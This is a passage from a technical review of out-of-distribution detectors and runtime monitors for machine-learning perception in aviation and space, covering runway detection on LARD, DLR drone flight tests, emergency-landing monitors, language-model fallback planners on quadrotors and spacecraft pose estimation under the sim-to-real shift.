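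A construction vehicle on the runway may well satisfy the gap assumption, given suitable features, but fog thickens gradually, so there is no gap between a slightly hazy image and a foggy one. Garov and Chaudhuri have results that don't assume a gap, but these still require that familiar and OOD inputs never overlap, along with other conditions such as a smooth density. The theory gives little reason to expect a detector to find the boundary by itself when weather and light change gradually.

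### What pretrained features and known shifts make achievable

Li and colleagues' criticism applies most strongly to networks trained only on the task. A network trained on very varied data has learned many distinctions that are not needed for the task, and some of these will separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, tested detection with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, without fine-tuning it or using class labels. They computed each input's Mahalanobis distance from a single average of the familiar features. The average AUROC was 99.1% on six easy pairings of small-image datasets. With 200 ImageNet classes as the familiar data, AUROC was 86.5% on SSB-hard and 90.8% on NINCO, the two "near" sets from OpenOOD. A smaller DINOv3 scored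 only 71.4% and 70.0% on those two sets.

They also tried a more elaborate detector, which trains a small diffusion model on the features. With the smallest DINOv3, it was 9 percentage points worse than the Mahalanobis distance on the two hard sets, but with the largest, the two detectors were practically equal. The choice between them seems to matter much less once the features are good enough.

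Density models also benefit from pretrained features. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) reports that likelihood works about as well as the leading methods when computed on these features instead of pixels. Likelihood did poorly with features from convolutional networks, the family that includes ResNet, so again the result depends on the network that supplies the features.

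These results weaken the claim that current methods are fundamentally mistaken, but they are consistent with Li and colleagues' view of where the information has to come from. At an AUROC of 86.5%, roughly one in seven pairs of familiar and unfamiliar images is still ranked the wrong way round. The good results are also on everyday photographs, which resemble DINOv3's training data. On narrow datasets such as tissue slides, pretrained features were excellent at recognising the wrong kind of image but poor at recognising a new class of the right kind, as the table above shows. This suggests that a pretrained filter used during landing could catch a gross fault, such as a badly corrupted image, but miss an unusual marking on the runway.

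Such a filter has drawbacks. Yang and colleagues set theirs to accept 99% of training images, which at ten images a second would mean about eight false alarms on a 77-second approach. Accepting more images is risky if the training data contain outliers. In a collection of rock photographs, outliers such as a picture of a marble countertop pushed the threshold so high that the filter became much less useful. The large version of DINOv3 also has about 300 million weights, about 150 times as many as the small runway detector that Dario and colleagues monitor.

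Detection is easier when the designer knows which shifts to expect. Outlier exposure and the extra class both work when the examples used in training resemble the later inputs, and Dang and colleagues' threshold experiments led to a similar conclusion. An aircraft designer can list many of the likely conditions, such as fog, glare, a dirty lens and sensor noise, and collect or simulate examples of each. The designer can then train and test a detector for those conditions like any other classifier, but a good result is evidence only about the listed conditions.

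Deliberately altered inputs are a separate case because an attacker can search for ones the detector misses. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) found that detectors are very unlikely to withstand small deliberate alterations unless they were trained on such alterations.

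## How well do monitors protect a runway detector?

The most direct public evidence comes from Dario and colleagues, who tested three monitors on a runway detector and counted how many of its errors each one caught. They chose simple methods to illustrate their framework, so the results are a baseline, and other monitors could probably do better.

### The images and the network

The images come from *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023), the predecessor of LARD 2.0. The team rendered most of them with Google Earth Studio, which draws satellite imagery as seen from any chosen camera position. Once someone has marked a runway's corners on the map, the program can calculate where they appear in every picture of that runway. The synthetic images all show a fully visible runway in clear daylight. The dataset also has 103 hand-labelled frames from videos of real landings.

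Ducoffe and colleagues varied the approaches by adding Gaussian noise to the midpoint of the permitted range for each of the six numbers that describe the aircraft's position and attitude. Because Gaussian noise is unbounded, it can push a number outside its range, which probably explains why Dario and colleagues found only 64% of the training images inside their operational design domain (ODD). If each number stayed within its range 93% of the time, independently of the others, all six would do so about 65% of the time. Bougacha and colleagues, who include several of LARD's creators, later wrote that this sampling had produced unrealistic landings.

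Dario and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained YOLOv5-n network for 20 epochs on 6,410 images of 22 runways, all inside the ODD, and used 1,458 images of five other runways for validation. They split the data by runway because pictures of one runway are so alike that a random split would have put near-copies in both sets. The test set has 2,212 synthetic images of 79 further runways, including some images taken from outside the ODD. They left out the real frames because a network trained only on synthetic images would have needed extra adaptation.

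Twenty-two runways is a small base for deciding what a familiar runway looks like. LARD 2.0 draws on about 980.

### Three monitors in series

An image has to pass the approach-cone check, then a check of the four image statistics (a method borrowed from work on air taxis), then the box monitor. The experiment took the aircraft's position and attitude from the dataset's records, which had no sensor error, whereas in flight they would come from satellite navigation and inertial sensors. The records don't include the weather, so the approach-cone check covers only the geometry.

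### Clean images and random rejection

Without a monitor, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the test images, or about 447. All three monitors together caught nearly half of these errors, leaving a residual hazard of 10.5%. But they also wrongly rejected 31.1% of all images, which is 39% of the network's correct outputs.

Rejecting images at random is a useful baseline, though Dario and colleagues do not include it. A monitor that rejects 40% of images at random catches 40% of the errors on average. The percentages below are calculated from the shares Dario and colleagues published.

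| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors caught | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20.2 |
| Approach geometry | 20.5 | 22.8 | 19.6 |
| Image statistics | 19.1 | 20.3 | 19.9 |
| Box monitor | 10.6 | 19.8 | 18.1 |
| Geometry and box monitor | 27.7 | 36.6 | 17.6 |
| All three | 40.8 | 48.0 | 17.7 |

The image-statistics monitor was hardly better than chance. It caught about 91 errors, while random rejection of the same number of images would catch 85 on average, give or take seven. The box monitor did much better, catching about 88 errors compared with 47 for random rejection.

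Together, the three monitors rejected 40.8% of images and caught 48% of errors, only slightly better than chance. As the last column shows, the network was still wrong on 17.7% of the images that passed every check, compared with 20.2% of images when there were no checks. Adding the image statistics to the other two monitors rejected another 13% of images without making the network any more accurate on those it accepted.

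Because the geometry monitor is meant to enforce the ODD, it is fairer to judge the other monitors only on images inside the cone. The image-statistics monitor rejected 18.1% of these images and caught 17.9% of the errors among them, which is no better than chance. The box monitor caught the same share of errors while rejecting 9.1% of the images.

Dario and colleagues mention 1% as an example of a cutoff for the image statistics. If they used it at both ends of all four statistics, the monitor should have rejected at most 8% of images that resemble the training data, but its false alarm rate was 19.1%. Some of the 79 test runways may have looked different from the 22 training runways, for instance because of snow or desert around them, without being harder to find.

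The combined safety gain from the three monitors, 9.7% of images, is not far below the sum of their separate gains, 12.7%. This shows that the monitors reject mostly different images, and Dario and colleagues take it as evidence that they complement each other. However, three monitors that rejected images at random would also reject mostly different ones, and their gains would add up in much the same way. Unrelated monitors with the same individual catch rates would together catch about 51% of errors, slightly more than the real ones did.

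They conclude that these monitors would leave the system available too little of the time for safety-critical use.

### Corrupted images

In the second experiment, Dario and colleagues altered the same 2,212 images in five ways, each at three levels of severity, to make 15 corrupted test sets. The geometry monitor was not involved, because the recorded position of the aircraft stayed the same. The figures are again percentages calculated from the published shares.

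| Corruption | Network wrong | Image statistics: rejected | Image statistics: errors caught | Box monitor: rejected | Box monitor: errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 19 | 20 | 11 | 20 |
| Brightness, small | 28 | 81 | 85 | 15 | 23 |
| Brightness, medium | 45 | 98 | 99 | 22 | 28 |
| Brightness, large | 61 | 100 | 100 | 30 | 34 |
| Defocus blur, small | 25 | 34 | 30 | 14 | 22 |
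| Defocus blur, medium | 42 | 100 | 100 | 21 | 22 |
| Defocus blur, large | 62 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 21 |
| Fog, small | 24 | 40 | 37 | 13 | 21 |
| Fog, medium | 26 | 79 | 76 | 14 | 22 |
| Fog, large | 29 | 95 | 96 | 17 | 27 |
| Frosted blur, small | 27 | 20 | 19 | 14 | 18 |
| Frosted blur, medium | 39 | 19 | 16 | 17 | 16 |
| Frosted blur, large | 41 | 72 | 70 | 19 | 20 |
| Noise, small | 32 | 99.8 | 100 | 15 | 12 |
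| Noise, medium | 60 | 100 | 100 | 18 | 6 |
| Noise, large | 82 | 100 | 100 | 13 | 6 |

The image-statistics monitor reduced the residual hazard to zero in six of the 15 sets, but it rejected 99.8% to 100% of the images in those six, and rejecting every image always removes the residual hazard. In all 15 sets, the share of errors it caught was within five percentage points of the share of images it rejected. So it detected many kinds of image corruption, but within a set it did not separate the images the network got wrong from the rest.

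This can still be useful. At the highest noise level, the network was wrong on 82% of images, so rejecting them all is sensible. At the lowest level, it was right on 68% of images, and the monitor rejected nearly all of those too. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such corruptions are rare in practice, but their rarity also limits the monitor's benefit. If one image in a hundred had medium noise and the rest were clean, the monitor would reject 19.9% of all images and catch 22.6% of all errors.

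Medium frosted blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, is the most worrying case. The network's error rate nearly doubled, from 20% to 39%, but the monitor rejected about as many blurred images as clean ones. Testing only noise and defocus would not have revealed this gap. Frosted blur moves pixels around locally, so it probably leaves the overall brightness, colour and amount of edges largely unchanged.

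The box monitor caught a smaller share of errors as noise increased, from 20% on clean images to 12%, 6% and 6% at the three noise levels. At the highest level it rejected 46% of the network's correct outputs but only 6% of its errors, so a random monitor would have done better.

### Errors without a box

The likely reason is that the network often drew no box at all. On clean images, Dario and colleagues report a recall of 78.1% (the share of runways the network found) and a precision of 86.9% (the share of its boxes that matched a runway). Every image has exactly one runway, so the network missed about 484 runways but drew only about 260 wrong boxes. It therefore missed the runway and drew no box in at least 224 images.

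This estimate is rough because 484 missed runways should mean at least 484 errors, not the 447 implied by the published error rate. Even so, about half of the errors on clean images seem to have been missing boxes. The box monitor checks values that belong to a detected runway, and it caught only 88 errors, so it apparently let images without a box pass. Heavy noise would make the network miss more runways and leave the monitor fewer detections to check.

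A much simpler rule, rejecting every image in which the detector finds no runway, might have beaten all three monitors. Every test image contains a runway, so a missing box is always an error, and the rule would have caught about half of the errors without rejecting a single correct output. Missing boxes are less dangerous than misplaced ones, because a landing system that receives no box can detect that it has no position. The published safety gains combine both kinds of error, so they don't show how many misplaced boxes the monitors caught.

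The corruptions are also artificial, and real conditions tend to occur in combination. Better images exist but are not public. Fritsch, Rügamer and Klushyn (2026), in *Keyline Detection with YOLO*, trained a runway detector on 6,730 images from 230 real approaches to 95 airports, by day and night and in varied weather. The frames show an average of 3.4 of the four runway corners, whereas LARD requires all four. The dataset belongs to Airbus, and the paper does not test a monitor on it.

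### Checking the corners against the runway's shape

Another way to catch a misplaced runway is to use the fact that its real dimensions are known. In their 2025 paper, Valentin and colleagues adapted a method that satellite navigation receivers use to find a faulty signal. The program finds the aircraft position and attitude that best fit the four predicted corners, calculates where the corners would appear from there, and measures the differences *r* between these points and the predictions. With σ for the error that the network expects in each coordinate, the score in simplified form is

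$$T = \sum_{k=1}^{4} \left( \frac{r_{x,k}^2}{\sigma_{x,k}^2} + \frac{r_{y,k}^2}{\sigma_{y,k}^2} \right)$$

A high score means that no position of the aircraft would make the runway look as the network has drawn it.

One advantage of this method is that the threshold can be calculated from theory. If the errors are Gaussian and have the predicted sizes, *T* follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, because there are eight measured coordinates and six unknowns. A threshold of about 21 would then give one false alarm an hour at ten images a second.

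Valentin and colleagues' network sometimes places the far end of the runway too close. To test the check on this mistake, they simulated an error of 184 metres on every validation image, and the resulting scores were clearly separate from the ordinary ones. However, they had split the LARD training images at random into training and validation sets, so the two sets probably show many of the same runways. The test also covers only one kind of error.

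They acknowledge that the check is weaker when errors at different corners are correlated. The corners give eight coordinates, and the aircraft's position and attitude have six unknowns, so six of the eight independent kinds of small corner error look just like a change in position or attitude. For example, if the network draws the whole runway slightly too small, the corners may be consistent with an aircraft that is further away.

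The threshold also depends on the expected errors being realistic, especially for rare large errors. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues, 2026) added error estimates to already trained networks without changing their predictions. On photographs of people, large errors were more common than under a Gaussian distribution. If errors in runway corners are distributed similarly, a threshold of 21 would give more false alarms than the theory predicts. The paper also applied the method to runways, but these estimates, too, hold only for conditions like those in the training data.

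### Monitoring features that an engineer can interpret

A box monitor flags when some internal value is out of range, but an engineer can learn very little from that. In their 2026 paper, Valentin and colleagues tried to build a monitor from internal features that people can recognise.

They trained a vision transformer to predict runway corners on LARD 2.0 images. The transformer divides each image into 256 patches and represents each patch as a vector of 384 numbers. They then searched for 512 directions in this vector space, called atoms, so that a weighted sum of only eight atoms closely approximates any patch's vector. The atoms are useful because some correspond to things an engineer would name, such as threshold markings, the edge of the tarmac or the horizon.

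Valentin and colleagues sorted the atoms by comparing how often each was active in four of the sources that supplied the images. They called an atom "contentful" if it was active about equally often in all four, since it presumably reflects the runway scene itself, and "stylistic" if its activity was concentrated in one or two, since it more likely reflects textures or colours peculiar to a simulator. They split the atoms at the median, so half are contentful by definition. In the part of the network that calculates the corners, 82% of the weight was on the contentful half.

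That figure is encouraging, but it doesn't distinguish a good network from a worse one. A second network, without pretraining, placed 80% of its weight on contentful atoms, a share statistically indistinguishable from the first network's. Yet its median error was 3.2 pixels, compared with 1.9 for the first.

The monitor itself is small. With *a*ⱼ equal to 1 if atom *j* is active in a summary of the image and 0 otherwise, it calculates

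$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_j \beta_j a_j)}}, \qquad b \le 0,\; \beta_j \ge 0$$

and raises an alarm when *p* is low. Because no weight can be negative, an active atom can only make the monitor more willing to accept the image. Training also pushes most of the weights to zero, which in one version left about 34 atoms, 78% of them contentful. An engineer could look at all 34.

This version reached an AUROC of 0.96, but the test was easier than the name "out-of-model-scope" suggests. Here the term refers to missing features, not wrong answers. Valentin and colleagues tested the monitor on crops that contained the runway and on crops from the same pictures with all four runway corners outside the frame. The score therefore shows that the monitor can usually distinguish images with the runway from images without it. The monitor was also trained on both kinds of crop, including the kind it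 was supposed to reject.

Even this would be useful in a landing system, because the corner network always outputs four corners, even when an earlier stage sends it a picture of a field. A monitor that detects the field would stop a false position from reaching the guidance system. A road or taxiway would be a harder test because it shares edges and markings with a runway.

It is still unknown whether the monitor catches bad corner estimates when a runway is present. The network's mean error on test images was 4.4 pixels, more than twice the median, because a minority of images had very large errors. Valentin and colleagues did not report whether the monitor flags those images, so testing this would be the obvious next experiment.

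### Enlarging the box

A system can make every box larger instead of rejecting doubtful ones. This helps because a box that cuts off part of the runway can make the search for the runway's corners fail. A box that is far too large is also bad, since the runway then takes up fewer pixels of the cropped image.

Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, used conformal calibration to choose the margins. On *n* held-out examples, they measured how far the true runway extended beyond the predicted box on each side. For each side they then sorted these distances and took the one at position

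$$\left\lceil \left(1-\frac{\alpha}{4}\right)(n+1) \right\rceil$$

as the margin. Here α is the share of failures they were willing to accept, divided equally among the four sides. If new images resemble the calibration examples, the enlarged box contains the whole runway with a probability of at least 1 − α, whatever network drew it.

With α set to 0.3, the target was for 70% of the enlarged boxes to contain the runway. In tests on LARD with two networks and two kinds of margin, between 73.9% and 77.1% did. All four results probably exceeded the target because dividing α among the sides tends to make the margins larger than necessary.

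The unmodified networks scored 97% and 98% on mean average precision, the usual measure. When Zouzou and colleagues also required each box to contain the entire runway, the scores fell to 0.8% and 1.3%. A low score is not very surprising, because if each side of a box is as likely to fall just inside the true edge as just outside, only about one box in 16 will contain the whole runway. Enlarging the boxes raised the stricter scores to between 53% and 57%, while the usual scores stayed above 92%.

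The average margin was between 7 and 12 pixels per side, depending on the network and the kind of margin. Fixed margins enlarge the box around a distant runway proportionally more than the box around a near one. For one network, they were about 12 pixels on the left and 9 on the right, which would double the width of a 20-pixel box but add only 5% to a 400-pixel one. Margins proportional to the size of the box avoid this, but they gave slightly lower coverage.

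A 70% target is far below what a landing system would need, and raising it by choosing a smaller α requires larger boxes. The guarantee is an average over all images, so coverage could be high close to the runway and poor at long range. Zouzou and colleagues note that the guarantee depends on the calibration images matching the conditions in use, so it does not carry over to fog if the margins were set in clear daylight. The method raises no alarm when conditions change, and it cannot help when the network misses the runway, because it only enlarges boxes the network has already drawn.

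## What have tests on drones and air taxis shown?

Dario and colleagues tested their runway monitors on rendered images. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) flight-tested similar monitors in October 2022 on a drone standing in for an air taxi. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes the system and the flights.

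The air taxi lands on a pad called a vertiport, and a network checks pictures from a downward-facing camera for people on the pad. If it detects anyone, the aircraft must wait or land elsewhere, so a false detection causes an unnecessary delay or diversion. The aircraft could kill someone the network misses. The network is YOLOv7-tiny, a small object detector. DLR trained it on HERIDAL, a public collection of aerial pictures from mountain search exercises, and on pictures from its own earlier flights.

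### How DLR set the limits

Torens and colleagues distinguish the conditions in which the aircraft may fly from the narrower operational design domain (ODD) in which the network should work.

| Parameter | Aircraft | Network | Reason for the network's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m | Planned height range of the team's pictures |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s | DLR's usual flying speeds, at which early pictures were sharp |
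| Camera angle | ±45° | ±10° | Estimate of how far the drone tilts when it speeds up or brakes |
| Area | One airfield | Four overlapping zones on the airfield | Uniform background |

The altitude range has the clearest link to the training data, because a person seen from higher up covers fewer pixels. The other limits are based more on engineering judgement. None of the limits, including the altitude range, is based on a measurement of where the network starts to fail.

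Each limit has its own sub-monitor. For altitude, the program subtracts the ground elevation on a terrain map from the height given by satellite navigation. It also checks whether the drone stays inside a "tube" around its planned route and reaches each waypoint on time.

Another monitor checks four image statistics: brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges. The team chose them after interviewing experts on machine perception, and Dario and colleagues later used the same four for runways. Some of the monitor's cutoffs are derived from the training images, while others are fixed and remove images too dark or blurred for any network. The team also computes a Mahalanobis distance over all four statistics to catch odd combinations of values.

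A safety switch combines the results. It treats the network's boxes as trustworthy only if no monitor raises an alarm.

### Twelve flights over mannequins

The drone, a hexacopter, flew the same route twelve times over an airfield at Cochstedt in Germany, with mannequins in place of people on all but the first flight. On six of the flights, the testers deliberately broke at least one of the network's limits. They flew the drone as low as 10 metres, as high as 80 metres or as fast as 15 metres per second, or tilted its camera by 45°. On the last flight, they put three layers of clear sticky tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera.

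These flights showed that the monitors can run on board alongside a network that can process up to 15 images a second. The zone monitor correctly tracked the drone from one area to the next. The route monitor raised an alarm when the drone left its planned path to fly home. A timer flagged two waypoints, one that the drone reached late and one that it never got close enough to.

None of the alarms affected the flight, because the monitors were not connected to the autopilot. The alarms appeared on a video feed watched by an operator on the ground. The monitors took their data from a second flight controller, because the software they needed was not stable enough to fly the aircraft.

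To measure errors, the team had to go back to the recordings and label a random sample of 587 of the 6,993 images. The sample contained 684 mannequins. The network found 51% of them, and 74% of the boxes it drew were correct. When the team left out every image taken outside the altitude, speed or camera limits, the figures rose to 87% and 96%.

Torens and colleagues do not report how many images this removed, so nobody can calculate the availability cost or compare the result with random rejection. But their figures do put a floor under the share of misses that the limits would have caught. The network found about 349 mannequins and missed about 335. Even if all 349 were in images within the limits, those images contained at most

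$$\frac{349}{0.87} \approx 401$$

mannequins, of which the network missed about 52. The other 283 misses, or 84%, must have been in images that the limits reject. Rounding in the published figures could change this by a point or so.

That is far better than any of the runway monitors did, but much of the difference comes from the choice of flights. Half of them broke the limits, some by a wide margin, and a network trained to find people from 20 to 50 metres will do worse from 80. If an air taxi kept to its limits, these checks would have almost nothing to reject, and the network would still miss 13% of the mannequins in each image. A hovering aircraft can take many images, which helps, but a mannequin that the network misses in one is probably hard to find in the next.

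The team used the taped lens to test the image statistics. Edges made up at most 1% of each taped image and at least 10% of each ordinary one, while the other three statistics hardly changed. A cutoff just below 10% would have caught all the taped images. This is good evidence that the monitor can detect a badly blurred lens, but weaker evidence that it can detect milder faults, since the same four statistics largely missed medium frosted blur in the runway experiment. The team also did not report how many mannequins the network missed through the tape, so it is unclear how many of the network's errors the monitor would have caught.

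### Choosing where to come down

An older study did count them, for a drone that must make an emergency landing in a city. *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022) used 70 labelled images instead of test flights. The images came from UAVid, a public set of city views taken from about 50 metres up.

The system starts with a segmentation network, which assigns every pixel to a category such as road, building, tree or moving car. It then discards every spot within about 3.4 metres of a road, car or building. It groups the remaining spots, picks a few from each group and ranks them by hazard, based on what each spot contains and how far it is from the nearest road, car or building. Low vegetation ranks as the safest category and trees as the most hazardous. People rank as less hazardous than trees because the drone comes down under a parachute.

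A monitor checks the spots one at a time, starting with the best, until it accepts one, and the drone goes there. If the monitor rejects them all, the drone parachutes down where it is.

The ranking made no mistakes when the team gave it correct labels for the training images, so the monitors concentrate on errors by the network. There were three:

- The recheck runs the network again on a full-resolution patch around the spot. The first pass uses a shrunken image, because a full-size one takes about a minute.
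- The uncertainty monitor also looks at every category to which the network gives a confidence above 0.25. If a pixel could be a tree or a person, both are acceptable and the pixel passes. If it could be a tree or a road, the monitor rejects the spot.
- Monte Carlo dropout runs the patch through the network ten times and uses the average confidence plus three standard deviations.

Guerin and colleagues tested the system on the original images and on five altered versions that imitated changes in weather or light, a shaking drone and camera faults. They gave each landing spot a true hazard score from 0 to 1, with 1 for any spot containing a forbidden pixel. In the table, "gain" is the average drop in that score. The network's gain is relative to opening the parachute immediately, and each monitor's gain is relative to using the network alone.

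| Condition | Network: gain | Recheck: unsafe / safe spots rejected | Recheck: gain | With uncertainty: unsafe / safe spots rejected | With uncertainty: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 82% / 11% | 0.14 | 90% / 19% | 0.12 |
| Brightness | 0.40 | 86% / 17% | 0.14 | 93% / 25% | 0.16 |
| Fog | 0.33 | 66% / 20% | 0.10 | 78% / 30% | 0.09 |
| Motion blur | 0.32 | 94% / 51% | 0.03 | 97% / 54% | 0.02 |
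| Shifted pixels | 0.50 | 70% / 14% | 0.13 | 81% / 25% | 0.05 |
| Pixel trap | 0.52 | 86% / 17% | 0.09 | 90% / 26% | 0.06 |

Fog worsened the performance of both the network and the recheck, which missed a third of the unsafe spots, up from a fifth. Under motion blur, the recheck caught nearly every unsafe spot but also rejected half of the safe ones, and it hardly helped the drone.

The uncertainty monitor caught more unsafe landing spots in all six conditions, but its gain was smaller in five of them. With shifted pixels, it caught 81% of unsafe spots instead of 70%, yet its gain fell by more than half because it also rejected more good landing spots.

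Dropout made little difference to safety and took about 35 seconds per image, compared with about 2 for the recheck. The network has only two dropout layers, which may explain the small effect. Guerin and colleagues concluded that existing monitors were not robust enough for safety-critical systems. They attributed the recheck's relative success to the extra information it gets from pixels that the first pass never used.

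Later work has moved from single images to video. *Vision-Based Risk Aware Emergency Landing for UAVs in Complex Urban Environments* (2025) tests a program that keeps looking for a safe area as it steers a simulated descent through real footage of four urban settings. It landed more safely than a program that picked spots at random, but that is a weak baseline.

### Language models on quadrotors

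Two teams have flown real quadrotors with detectors or fallback planners that use language models. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) first flew a quadrotor over a cluttered floor to record normal observations. In later flights, an object detector listed the objects in the camera's view, and a small language model turned the list into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning. If the vector was too far from those of the normal observations, the system raised an alarm and asked a larger model, GPT-3.5, whether the drone should change its plan.

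The drone was supposed to land on a red box, and it did so when nothing was in the way. When another drone occupied the red box, it diverted to a blue one, and when both were occupied, it went to a holding area. Finally, the team put a keyboard, which the drone had not encountered before, on the floor. The detector raised an alarm, GPT-3.5 classified the keyboard as harmless, and the drone landed as planned. The second stage thus addresses one of the main objections to OOD detection, that many unfamiliar things don't matter.

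The drone's computer listed the objects and computed the embedding nearly 19 times a second. GPT-3.5 took an average of 3.1 seconds to answer over the internet, and GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds. To allow for the delay, the planner slows the drone and keeps its escape routes open until the answer arrives. In 500 simulated emergencies, the drone always reached the refuge the model had chosen, compared with 15% of the time when a planner started work only after the danger appeared.

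Those simulations did not test whether the choice of refuge was right. In a separate test on written descriptions of air-taxi flights, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones. Much stronger models exist now, so these scores are mainly of historical interest.

Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, ran the slow model queries before an alarm instead of after it. During normal flight, a vision-language model picks out possible landing places and another model lists things that could go wrong, such as high temperature or construction work. These queries took about 4 to 16 seconds. After an alarm, the drone compares nearby objects with the list, which took 0.011 seconds, and plans a route, which took 1.28 seconds.

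In an indoor demonstration, the quadrotor avoided roofs with a fire, construction or parked cars and landed on a garden roof. External motion-capture cameras tracked its position, but an aircraft outdoors would not have such cameras. The method also assumes that another monitor has raised the alarm, so its results cover only the fallback, not the detector.

*Stress-Query and Temporal Reliability of Vision-Language Models as copilots*, a simulation study from October 2026, still allows for delays of several seconds per query. A simple rule-based controller, running 30 to 50 times a second, flies the drone and slows it down while the model processes a query.

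### Simulation, recordings and live flights

Simulation is the practical way to count accidents. In *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025) simulated over 5,000 flights among obstacles, many of which ended in near misses or crashes. They trained an autoencoder to recognise erratic steering from the commands of the drone's obstacle-avoidance program, which is not a neural network. The autoencoder detected up to 93% of erratic decisions, and up to 96% of its alarms were correct. It was less reliable at predicting danger, detecting at most 87% of unsafe states, with at most 74% of its alarms correct. Between 11% and 36% of unsafe states followed no noticeable hesitation, so a monitor of this kind would have had little to detect.

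A test that connects the detector to the controls can also measure the detector's effect on the mission. In *Improving the Resilience of Quadrotors in Underground Environments* (2025), an OOD score switches a quadrotor from a fast learned controller to a slower, safer one when its surroundings look unfamiliar. The combination's success rate was at most two percentage points below that of the safe controller alone, and it finished much sooner. The difference in success rate could come from missed alarms, or from switching when the quadrotor is in a position that is difficult for the safe controller to handle.

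Recorded flights provide real images, and a team can run several monitors on the same ones. They are also a cheap way to test a system in a new place. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, set a person detector's threshold at one location to give a chosen number of false detections per image. At new locations, the same threshold gave 1.7 to 3.4 times as many.

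OOD detectors can also become less reliable in new places. Sinha and colleagues tested a CLIP-based detector in simulated driving. Its false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 57% when its library of normal images came only from other routes. DLR flew at a single airfield, so its results don't show how often its monitors would raise false alarms at another vertiport.

The network might also be worse at finding people there. In Venkat and Anjali's own footage, a detector ranked a motionless person in earth-coloured clothes among its 16 strongest candidates at most 7.5% of the time. They also describe a real search in which a detector that had found 84% of people in the HERIDAL dataset examined 18,759 frames without producing a useful lead.

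Live flights test whether the software runs fast enough on a small computer, with real vibration, sensor delays and radio links. They remain less common than simulation, and *Development and Testing for Perception Based Autonomous Landing of a Long-Range QuadPlane* (2025) calls real-world validation of such camera systems "underexplored". The flights described here were too few to estimate how often a monitor misses an error, and the researchers staged the anomalies. Sinha and colleagues used the alarms to steer the drone, but only in a handful of arranged scenes. DLR has not yet connected its monitors to the autopilot, but says that is its next step.

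## How do detectors fare in spacecraft, cars and engineering models?

The drones flew over mostly ordinary scenes with a few staged surprises, but a spacecraft that approaches another one to refuel, repair or remove it may never receive an ordinary image. Its camera network has to estimate the other craft's pose (its position and orientation). Engineers train the network on computer-generated images because nobody can collect thousands of labelled photographs in orbit. Every real photograph is therefore somewhat unfamiliar, and a detector that flagged all of them would be useless. It should instead flag the ones the network gets wrong.

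### Spacecraft and the SPEED+ photographs

*SPEED+* (Park, Märtens and colleagues, 2021) is the standard test of this problem. It contains 59,960 synthetic images of Tango, a satellite from the PRISMA mission, and 9,531 photographs of a half-scale model in a laboratory at Stanford. One robot arm holds the model and another holds the camera, so at close range the team knows the true pose to within millimetres and a fraction of a degree. The "lightbox" set has 6,740 of the photographs, in which diffuse panels imitate sunlight reflected from Earth. The "sunlamp" set has the other 2,791, in which an arc lamp imitates direct sunlight and causes strong reflections and lens flare. None of the photographs shows a spacecraft in orbit, although researchers often call them real.

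Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026), in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, tested whether a pose network's stated uncertainty holds up on these photographs. Their network locates 11 known points on the satellite. For each point *k* it gives a most likely pixel *q*ₖ and a probability *p*ₖ for that pixel. Around each prediction they draw a disk, which contains the true position *y*ₖ if

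$$\lVert y_k - q_k \rVert \le \frac{\tau}{p_k}$$

They set τ so that all 11 true points lie inside their disks in a target share of images, using conformal calibration, the method Zouzou and colleagues used to enlarge runway boxes. The system then considers every pose that would put all the points inside their disks, and raises an alarm if there is none.

The table gives percentages of the photographs. A "silent miss" means that some poses fit the disks, but the true one does not.

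| Photographs | Calibration images | Target | True pose fits | Alarm | Silent miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightbox | Synthetic | 90 | 80.4 | 11.6 | 8.0 |
| Lightbox | Synthetic | 70 | 10.4 | 46.1 | 43.5 |
| Lightbox | Translated | 90 | 93.6 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Lightbox | Translated | 70 | 92.1 | 6.5 | 1.3 |
| Sunlamp | Synthetic | 90 | 66.0 | 15.9 | 18.1 |
| Sunlamp | Synthetic | 70 | 1.5 | 72.4 | 26.0 |
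| Sunlamp | Translated | 90 | 92.9 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| Sunlamp | Translated | 70 | 87.9 | 9.0 | 3.1 |

With synthetic calibration images, coverage fell well short of both targets. On the sunlamp photographs at the 90% target, the alarm missed more than half of the cases in which the true pose did not fit.

A silent miss is not necessarily a dangerous error. In the examples Chenni and colleagues show for the 70% target, the median disk radius was below 4 pixels, so a point only five pixels off would usually count as a miss. At the same target, the estimated position was within 4.8 centimetres of the truth for half of the sunlamp photographs, but 72.4% of the photographs triggered an alarm, so at least 22% triggered one despite an error that small.

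The remedy, shown in the "translated" rows, is to use an image-translation program, CycleGAN, to make the synthetic calibration images look like the laboratory photographs. The satellite's shape and pose stay the same, so the labels remain valid, and τ now reflects the larger errors the network makes on such images. A second translation program gave nearly identical results.

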